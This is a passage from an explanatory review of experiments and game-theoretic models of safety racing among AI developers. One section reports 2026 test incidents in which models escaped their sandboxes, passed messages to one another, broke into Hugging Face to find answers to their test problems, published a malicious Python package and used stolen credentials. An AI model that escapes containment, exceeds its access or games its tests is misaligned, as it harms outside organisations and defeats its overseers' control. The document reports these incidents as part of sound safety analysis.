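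Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. People did not choose unsafe development significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The main findings came from later exploratory analysis. When a player had just chosen safe development and the two companies were level, the odds that the player would next choose unsafe development were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

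The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step they were ahead, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When the player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, the estimated odds rose slightly with each step ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that these are only associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

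Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether developers cut safety in response to a rival. It does not test whether the least motivated developer starts the decline, since both players faced the same payoffs. A careless company also risked only its own earnings, because it could not cause an accident that harmed the careful one.

### Language models in the same games

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same race in pairs and compared them with the human participants. A Gemini model that the table leaves out fell between the other two:

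| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. The models also differed in what they reacted to. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two Gemini models it was the maximum risk, which had made little difference to people.

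In races with three to five players, falling behind had no consistent effect on safety choices. GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20 percent of its turns when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. But when the researchers described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose unsafe development more often when leading (63 percent) than when last (50 percent).

A model may also play the game without understanding it. Pham and colleagues found that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The larger models may well do better, but plausible moves do not prove that a model understood the incentives.

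In weakest-link games, language models avoid the collapse more often than people do. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open models in six games. The weakest-link game, with ten players over five rounds, was the easiest. There, 64 percent of results were close to the best possible, compared with 2.4 percent in an ordinary public goods game. Each model played with copies of itself, which may have made the other players easier to predict, much as sharing a cost seems to have done for the Valencia students.

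Models can also learn to do what they announce under this rule. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models in groups of five announce an effort level before choosing one. Over ten rounds, the share of broken announcements fell from 57 to 11 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 72 to 10 percent for Llama-4-Maverick, while Claude Opus 4.6 never broke one. When the researchers mixed models from different companies across their six games, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps lasted all ten rounds.

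### From small stakes to companies

Larger stakes do not seem to solve the problem of failing to coordinate. The Texas students could earn only about $6 to $35 in a two-hour session. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) reports a public goods game with 2,591 villagers in Honduras, who earned between 2 and 5.5 days' income. Contributions soon split into a high path and a low one, and players rarely moved from one to the other.

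Groups in which about 60 percent of members gave more than average in the early rounds were very likely to keep contributing at a high level. A minority of low contributors did not usually prevent this, although the game followed the sum rule.

Students and companies differ in more than the size of their payments. Executives, investors and customers influence what a developer spends on safety, and none of these experiments included anything like them. Developers also meet the same few rivals repeatedly and can talk in public, conditions that raised effort in the laboratory. But the students learned the exact minimum after every round, while a developer can see only part of what its rivals do.

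Devetag and Ortmann note that researchers have rarely matched the costs and benefits in these games to real ones, so the figure of 72 percent who fell to the lowest effort is not an estimate for any industry. The direction of an effect, such as the advantage of small groups and permanent partners, is more likely to carry over than its size. Language models add little because, like the human players, they have no shareholders or customers, though their behaviour would matter directly if developers let them make decisions about safety investment.

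The biggest difference between the experiments and AI development is the consequence of a failed attempt. A student who chose 7 and earned 10 cents could try again in the next round, but a developer that delays a model by six months and finds that no rival has followed may be unable to delay again.

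## Does AI safety depend on the least careful developer?

If a developer delays a model and no rival follows, the value of the delay depends on how the developers' efforts combine. On the most pessimistic view it is worth nothing, because one careless company can undo whatever the others do. The reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A serious failure at any one developer can harm everyone.
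2. The other developers' care cannot prevent or offset that harm.
3. The lowest safety effort therefore sets the whole group's safety.

Blomquist and colleagues come close to this argument when they sort AI safety work by how efforts combine. They put basic safety measures and monitoring under the weakest-link rule because unsafe development in one country could endanger all the others. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), an analysis of OpenAI's safety policy, supports the second premise. Even if OpenAI dealt with every risk from its own systems, other companies could still release dangerous systems.

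The strongest case that it does comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that society needs to worry about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer paused to add safeguards while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet.

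Anthropic still promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations in two situations, and both fit the weakest-link game. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay its most capable models until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Such a developer can choose its stand-alone level, since nobody else's effort limits the result. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions. When a careless rival is close behind, it promises much less, although it says it would still strongly consider a pause.

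Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it releases the company from a burdensome promise. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, accepts in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not keep. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how other companies react.

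Anthropic's reasoning also does not follow a strict weakest-link rule. If only the lowest effort counted, losing a careful developer's safety research would not matter. It matters only if that research makes other developers' models safer or helps people defend themselves, and in that case the second premise is at least partly false.

### How far a failure reaches

Many experts think that AI could do harm on the scale the first premise requires. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm. A loss of $100 billion would not hurt everyone, though, and the estimates don't separate failures at a single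 developer from harms with many causes.

A developer also needs a capable model to do that much damage. A careless company with a weak model may be less dangerous than a fairly careful one with a very strong model, so the developer that makes the least effort doesn't always pose the most risk. But careless developers may not be limited to weak models for long. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon match those that in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

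That break-in is also evidence against the second premise, because Hugging Face used another developer's model to defend itself. Its staff first tried a model from a leading lab, but the safeguards on that model's hacking abilities got in their way. According to Fortune (2026), they switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other developers' work can therefore help to contain a failure, but here the more permissive model was more useful. A developer that removes a safeguard may make both attacks and defence easier.

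However, defenders need time to respond, and the harm must be one they can repair. A company can replace stolen passwords, but nobody can quickly reverse a pandemic that an AI model helped someone start. The second premise is most convincing for harms that spread faster than anyone can respond.

### Careful developers can fail too

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because if a failure at any developer can harm everyone, a failure at a careful developer can too.

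Suppose that developers A, B and C each have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, and that D has a 5 percent chance. These figures are only illustrative. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is one minus the product of each developer's chance of avoiding them:

1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95) = 5.3 percent

| Change | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
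|---|---|
| None | 5.3% |
| D halves its risk | 2.8% |
| A halves its risk | 5.2% |
| A, B and C eliminate their risk | 5.0% |
| A, B and C become as careless as D | 18.5% |

D's improvement lowers the total by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly 50 times as much as A's, which lowers it by about 0.05. D's improvement is probably also cheaper, since a careless company has usually not yet taken the easiest precautions. Further effort by A, B and C helps only a little here.

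The last row shows the value of the care that A, B and C already take. If they dropped to D's level, the risk would more than triple, whereas under a strict weakest-link rule it would stay the same. The number of developers also matters. Fifty careful developers with a risk of 0.1 percent each would together have a 4.9 percent chance of an accident, about the same as D alone.

D's carelessness also only slightly weakens the others' reasons to be careful. A's precautions make a difference only in years when nobody else causes a catastrophe, and D causes a catastrophe in only 5 percent of years. A's effort is therefore worth about 5 percent less than it would be if D were as careful as the rest. In the weakest-link game, D's low effort made any further effort by A worthless. Here, D would need a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year to cut the value of A's effort by about half.

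### The break-ins of 2026

The example assumes that careful developers rarely fail and that their failures are unrelated. Both assumptions look doubtful after 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI's models had to break out first, which they did by finding flaws in software that OpenAI ran internally. They used the software to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test problems. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the problems the models discussed came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

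Anthropic's models were already online, because a configuration error had left an outside partner's tests open to the internet. Anthropic describes four incidents. In the one that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

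Meta's case also began with a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The security firm Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) reported that Google's models entered three companies' systems, again in a test that Irregular ran.

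Developers without a reputation for carelessness also had these failures. GovAI notes that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind. If three developers each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of such a failure in a given year, the chance of all three having one that year would be one in a billion. The 0.1 percent figure was meant for catastrophes, which careful developers may still be very unlikely to cause. But their risk of break-ins during tests must have been far higher, or the incidents must have had a common cause.

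Both seem to be true. Irregular's statement suggests that Anthropic and Meta ran into the same fault, and Irregular was also testing Google's models. Suppose the 0.1 percent risk at each of A, B and C came entirely from one supplier's mistake. The weakest link would then be the supplier, a company that doesn't train AI models. The chance of any accident among the three would be 0.1 percent rather than 0.3 percent, but all three would fail together, and one repair at the supplier would protect them all.

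However, the fault does not fully explain what the models did once they were online. Anthropic found that they tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic had not found misbehaviour this serious in its tests before release. A developer can therefore put a lot of effort into safety and still miss a danger, because nobody yet has a reliable way to find it.

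The number of known incidents is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. These tests were part of the developers' safety work, and the developers had turned off some safeguards to find out what the models could do. A company that ran no such tests would have had no such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online.

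Companies that search harder also find more incidents. Anthropic missed one of its four incidents in its first search. It later widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as severe. Google's incidents happened in May but did not become public until September, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Other developers may have had similar failures that they never noticed or reported.

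In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) blamed the industry's testing norms rather than one careless company, and called for federal standards for testing and containment. The incidents support that view for failures of this kind. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic accidents, where one developer could still be far more dangerous than the rest.

### Misuse, research and shared information

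Misuse fits the weakest-link rule better than accidents do. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try several models and use whichever refuses least. If the models from developers A, B and C refuse but D's helps, the three refusals do little to prevent the misuse.

But D's model must also be capable enough to help. Anthropic sets one threshold for models that could help people with a basic scientific education make known biological or chemical weapons. It sets another for models that could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to create a new weapon of this kind. If only A's model has passed the second threshold, D's model cannot yet help anyone create a new weapon, so preventing this misuse depends on A's safeguards. If D needs six months to catch up, those safeguards give governments six months to prepare. Anthropic plans to help governments by identifying the most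 worrying routes to such weapons and recommending ways to detect them early.

A careful developer can also be the weak link if its security is poor, because a thief who steals its model can remove the safeguards. Anthropic therefore recommends that developers protect their most capable models against the strongest likely attackers that are not part of an industry-wide safety regime. Members would not need to treat one another as threats, so a developer that refused to join could raise everyone else's security costs, even if its own models never harmed anyone.

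Safety research instead resembles the best-shot rule, because once one developer publishes a new technique, the others don't have to discover it again. Blomquist and colleagues classify breakthroughs in proving that AI systems behave correctly as best-shot. They treat work on common standards for safety assessment as closer to the sum rule, since it needs contributions from many participants. One company's work can spread widely, as Anthropic's safety framework did. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks and says that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on them.

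However, a published technique protects people only from models whose developers apply it. D may get the technique for free, but it still has to spend staff time and computing power to use it. So even if discovery follows the best-shot rule, everyone's safety can still depend on whether D uses the technique.

Better techniques can even lead a developer to take more risk. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this the "dangerous valley" problem. Research may make a system safe enough that its developer wants to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a release would earn D $10 billion and bring no other benefits, while an accident would cost society $100 billion, of which D would bear $20 billion. D would release the model if the chance of an accident were below 50 percent, but the release would benefit society only if the chance were below 10 percent.

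If free research by A lowers D's risk from 60 to 30 percent, D releases a model it would otherwise have held back. Society gains $10 billion from the release but can expect to lose $30 billion from accidents. If D had to bear the full $100 billion loss from an accident, it would wait until the risk fell to 10 percent, as society would. The developers that would lose least from an accident are therefore the most likely to release a model too early after a partial improvement in safety. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* also warns that a model that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is more dangerous when that user wants to do harm.

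Information about failures comes closest to the sum rule. A company that conceals its failures leaves the others with less to learn from, but each report that is shared can still help them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found its first three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, made a similar point in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety.

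### The epidemic model applied to developers

Most of these cases lie somewhere between the weakest-link and sum rules, as does Noori and colleagues' epidemic, in which poorly motivated people drag the group down without setting its level. To apply that model to AI, each of its parts needs a counterpart among developers:

| Epidemic model | Closest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | A serious accident | People catch the disease only from others, but a developer can cause an accident by itself |
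| Infection cost | What the developer itself would lose | An accident can cost other developers just as much |
| Contribution | Safety effort | A person contributes all or nothing, but a developer can choose any amount |
| Contact | A route by which one developer's failure reaches another, such as common software | Leading developers are few and share many of the same routes |
| Group | Developers that benefit from the same research and public trust | People outside the industry benefit too |

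The most important difference is how infections and accidents begin. In the epidemic, a small number of defectors did little harm because the disease could die out around them. But every new AI model brings a new chance of an accident, so a single careless developer can sustain the risk however careful the others are. The epidemic model therefore understates the danger of a small careless minority of developers.

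AI also differs from the epidemic in its pattern of contacts, because the best-connected participants may be suppliers rather than developers. A failure in a public software library or at a testing firm can spread to many companies, but the supplier may bear little of the loss. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated AI infrastructure providers among the groups least vulnerable to AI's risks and gave them comparatively little responsibility for preventing harm. If the experts are right about the vulnerability, the best-connected participants in AI lack the motive that led their counterparts in the epidemic to take precautions.

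Precautions in the epidemic also protected the people who took them. A developer's safety effort reduces its own accidents but offers little protection against a catastrophe that a rival causes, so developers lack much of the self-interest that produced cooperation in the model.

### If everyone would lose from a catastrophe

Noori and colleagues made people unequally motivated by making infection cost some of them more than others. A catastrophe that hit all developers equally would seem to remove that difference, because even the least careful company would have as much to lose as the rest.

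But developers can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each developer 100 and a safety measure costs 2. A thinks the measure would make a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely, so it is worth 5 to A. D thinks it would lower the chance by only half a percentage point, so it is worth 0.5 to D. A adopts the measure and D does not, although both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe.

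*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes a similar situation, in which two groups with different beliefs and values might each expose the public to risks that would harm both groups. Values matter because a group that badly wants to build a powerful system first may accept a risk that another group would refuse, even if they agree on how large the risk is.

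Developers can also differ in their private losses. If the same measure would also prevent a smaller accident that D expects to cost it 2 in lost sales, the measure's total value to D rises to 2.5. D then adopts it, even though its view of catastrophes hasn't changed. A company close to bankruptcy has little money to lose even in a catastrophe, although its staff would be in as much danger as everyone else.

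Developers could be equally motivated to prevent a catastrophe and still have only weak motivation. If a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm to each of four developers and 10,000 to everyone else combined, their motivation would be equal, but each developer would take into account less than 1 percent of the total harm.

Developers' beliefs about risk may converge after a visible failure. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and said it was strengthening its safeguards. But a developer that regards the other break-ins as a testing firm's configuration error has less reason to change its estimate of the risk.

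## Formal models of competing AI developers

A developer that considers a catastrophe unlikely may take more risks to finish ahead of its competitors. In the public goods games described earlier, a careful player could waste its effort, but players weren't competing to finish first. Most formal models of AI development add a prize for finishing first, and a developer that slows down may lose that prize to a careless rival. This gives the careful developer a reason to cut its safety effort even if the rival's accidents could never hurt it.

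### Only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety level, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels do not directly affect the outcome, so a reckless team does harm only if it wins or if fear of losing to it leads the winner to take fewer precautions.

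In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care which team succeeds, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams differ in capability, but they all have the same enmity and therefore the same motivation.

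Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With four teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, every team chooses 0.5 and the probability of a disaster is 50 percent. If enmity is 0.5 instead, or if only two teams compete, they all choose complete safety.

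Information makes the race more dangerous. In the example with four teams, the probability of a disaster rises to 60 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 61 percent if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In the second case the most capable team always wins, but it has to set its safety level, s, low enough that the runner-up doesn't gain by overtaking it. If the leader is ahead in capability by Δ, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − Δ to overtake, and that level is then its payoff. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, that level is 0.3.

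That formula uses the runner-up's enmity because only the runner-up is deciding whether to overtake. So if enmity differed between teams, a leader that hated taking risks would still have to take them when a close rival badly wanted to win, though a large lead would remove this pressure. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives a related result for computing power, where a large enough subsidy lets one developer win the race and still be very safe.

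### How unsafe development spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models races between pairs of players from a population of 100. Safe players pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe players avoid the cost and advance at a higher speed, s, but with probability p they lose everything they have earned. Some players start safely and then repeat their rival's previous move. Everyone has the same costs and prizes, and players tend to imitate those who earn more.

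In a short race, almost all the value is in the final prize, B. Two safe players who finish together after W rounds share it, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe players finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1 − p) × s × B/(2W) per round. Everyone is therefore better off when all play safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe player that meets a safe one wins the whole prize. With s = 1.5, the boundaries are:

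| Risk to an unsafe player | Better for everyone | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Players who worked out their own interests would do a little better than players who imitate. Against a safe rival, playing unsafe yields (1 − p) × s × B/W per round, which is less than the B/(2W) from playing safe when the risk p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 67 percent here. If the risk is between 67 and 78 percent, nobody in an entirely safe population would gain by switching to unsafe play, but unsafe play would still win under imitation.

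A safe player earns almost nothing against an unsafe rival in a short race, whatever the risk. This is partly because the safe player in the model cannot collect the prize when its rival fails. If the safe player could, playing safe would be the better choice against a rival that was likely enough to fail. Han and colleagues also allow for disasters that hurt other players as well, and find the same boundaries.

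Longer races favour caution because the rewards along the way count for more than the final prize. With a risk of 60 percent, unsafe players come to dominate short races, while safe players and those who copy their rival's last move come to dominate long ones.

In these races, any player can meet any other. Cimpeanu and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings*, put the players on networks instead. When a few players had far more connections than the rest, the behavior that spread conflicted much less often with what was best for everyone, which reduced the need for regulation. These well-connected players, like the hubs in Noori and colleagues' epidemic, have more influence than the others but value safety the same way.

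### Racing and pacing

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot react to what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose capabilities each grow at a speed the firm can change at any moment, between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g, below full speed. Neither firm can raise the threshold by spending money, so a firm can be careful only by slowing down.

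There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time. The hazard, meaning the chance of a disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, and never falls as that distance grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then each firm earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

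Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise if they advance equally.

For example, let α be 0.2 and β be 0.1, with capability measured in years of full-speed progress, and let the threshold rise half as fast as a firm can. If both firms race, their profits grow at 10 percent a year. If both pace, which means advancing along the threshold together, their profits grow at 5 percent but they face no risk. A leader can also pace while its rival races to catch up, in which case its profits stay flat. Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The table shows a firm's profit growth minus the hazard it faces:

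| What the firms do | Hazard of 3% a year | Hazard of 7% | Hazard of 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 7% | 3% | −2% |
| Both pace | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The leader paces and the follower races | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a hazard of 3 percent, both developers do better by racing, and no agreement to pace could last. At 7 percent, both prefer pacing, but a leader whose rival will race regardless does better by racing too. At 12 percent, the leader does better by pacing for a while, even against a rival that always races.

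Fudenberg and Koh prove that there are three such regions in general:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between that level and (1 − g) × α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g) × α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In the example, the boundaries are 5 and 10 percent a year. If the hazard grows with distance, the same boundaries apply to the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. In these equilibria, each firm considers only current capabilities and the current threshold. Even if firms can respond to the whole history, racing is the only possible outcome when the hazard is low and they discount the future heavily enough.

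In the middle region, a careful leader's best choice depends on what it expects from its rival. Slowing down means giving up its lead in return for lasting safety if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, but only a short period without risk if the rival keeps racing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down temporarily while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing at once.

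Pacing also has to start early enough, because firms with capabilities already far above the threshold would face a long and dangerous wait for safety to catch up and may do better to keep racing. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

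### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, the new capability is hidden from rivals and produces neither profit nor risk. If one firm secretly speeds up, its rival finds out only after the lag, when the rival is already behind. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot catch up because both firms have the same top speed.

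In the middle region, pacing can therefore last only if the lag is short enough. In the example with a hazard of 7 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, the longest lag that permits pacing is about 4.7 years. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, it is only about one year, because cheating is less dangerous for the cheater. Above the upper boundary, where a firm would pace even if its rival raced, pacing can last however long the lag is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who monitor a company's internal progress could shorten the lag.

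Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns its rival is close can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can react to each other, seeing a rival's progress also lets them punish cheating, and the threat of punishment can keep both slow.

### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

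Hirshleifer thought that the weakest-link rule would produce relatively good results. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, keeps that rule but adds a competition. Each of N players chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. There is an unknown critical level of x, the same for everyone, and a catastrophe follows if any player exceeds it. The probability of a catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest choice. If there is no catastrophe, a player wins a prize with probability

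x^α / (the sum of all players' x^α)

Here α measures how decisive an advantage is. Every player loses 1 in a catastrophe, and player i values the prize at πᵢ. A player that values the prize more is less motivated to be careful.

Suppose that D's restrictions are looser than A's. D's choice then sets the risk, so A can loosen its restrictions to match D's and improve its chance of winning without changing the risk. Every player therefore chooses the same level of restriction in any equilibrium without random choices. The careful players give up all their extra care, as they do under the ordinary weakest-link rule, but here they do so only to improve their chance of winning, because restrictions have no other drawback.

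The player that values the prize most also determines which levels are possible, since it is always the first to gain by going further. Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises in proportion to x. In the best equilibrium, the probability of a catastrophe is

1 / [1 + (N² / (N − 1)) × (1 + π/N) / (α × π)]

where π is the most reckless player's value. With four players, π = 0.1 and α = 3, this gives 5.2 percent. With α = 30 it gives 35 percent, although even the most reckless player thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. If α is high enough, everyone removes all restrictions. As under the ordinary weakest-link rule, there are also worse equilibria, and maximum recklessness is always one of them.

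This is a clear case of one unmotivated developer lowering everyone else's care, but it depends on all the players having the same critical level. If each technology had its own critical level, A's restrictions would reduce the risk even when D was reckless, much as in the earlier example where four developers had independent accidents. The result also weakens if advancing the technology costs money. Polborn notes that players who value winning much less than the others may then choose a lower level than the others do.

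### Do more competitors make the race worse?

Polborn finds that the risk of catastrophe is highest with two players, provided that no player values winning more than it fears a catastrophe. In the example with α = 3, the risk is 6.7 percent with two players and 5.2 percent with four. A player with many rivals gains less from a small increase in recklessness because it has to beat more of them, but a catastrophe would be just as deadly for it.

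In a later model, however, adding competitors increases the risk of disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed.

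The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect risk. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from building human-level AI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a disaster would hurt them even if they dropped out. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers behind the model work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then increase both its safety work and its speed.

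The two models can reach different conclusions because they treat care differently. In Polborn's model, the only downside of imposing restrictions is a lower chance of winning, whereas in the later model speed and safety compete for the same staff and computing power. The later model seems closer to how a real developer budgets, while Polborn's is closer to a decision about what to let a finished AI system do.

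### When a careless rival does not lower others' care

A careless rival can even give a developer a reason to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy an AI system now or test it privately and decide later. Either system may be unsafe, and if one is, the other is more likely to be too. The firm that deploys first gains a larger market share, but everyone learns from the result.

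If private tests are accurate, a firm has little to learn from its rival's deployment, and both may release too early. If tests are poor, a firm may prefer to let the other go first so that it can avoid repeating any mistake. Choi and colleagues find cases in which fewer firms deploy early than would maximise their joint profits. Learning from a rival works only because a firm in the model can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent further harm, so it would not be possible after a disaster that ended both firms.

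The everyday accidents in Tsoy's model give a careful firm little reason to react. Travel agencies that rent a language model can add their own safety training to the developer's. Under Tsoy's simplifying assumptions, an agency has a target for total safety and adds whatever the developer has not supplied. If the target is 100 units and the developer's work is worth 60, the agency adds 40. If the work is worth 120, the agency adds nothing.

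An agency's target does not depend on how much other agencies spend on their own training, so a careless competitor would not change it. When the developer cuts its effort, the agencies make up the difference, up to their target, as contributors do under a sum rule. They can do this because each agency's spending prevents accidents with its own chatbot. However, the agencies all have the same costs, so Tsoy does not examine what happens when some have more to lose than others.

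### How strong is each motive to race?

Developers may race because they are impatient, because others bear part of the risk they create, or because they want to beat their rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each reason contributes. In the model, three identical labs each put a fixed 5 percent of their computing power into safety research and choose how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The model follows the labs from AI that can do the work of a machine learning engineer to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that gets there earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

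Slowing down by a month gives safety research more time, which usually lowers the total hazard. Gan asks how large that reduction must be before a lab accepts the delay:

| Motive | Formula | Reduction required per month of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 points |
| Rivals bear part of the hazard | (N − 1) × r | 0.50 points |
| Better odds of the prize | κ × (N − 1) × π | 7.50 points |

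Here r is the monthly discount rate, N is the number of labs, and π, the prize's share of everything at stake, is one half. The sensitivity κ is 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning. A lab that counts all three motives slows down only if a month's delay lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points. If the labs followed a common rule, 0.25 points would be enough, because they would count the whole hazard and a shared delay would not change anyone's odds of winning.

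The figure for the prize is large partly because of the method. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, then sets κ to whatever value makes that choice an equilibrium. The figure is therefore the strength of contest needed to explain such a fast race, rather than a measurement of the actual contest. The starting risk, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, is also an assumption, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

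Removing one motive at a time changes the outcome as follows:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
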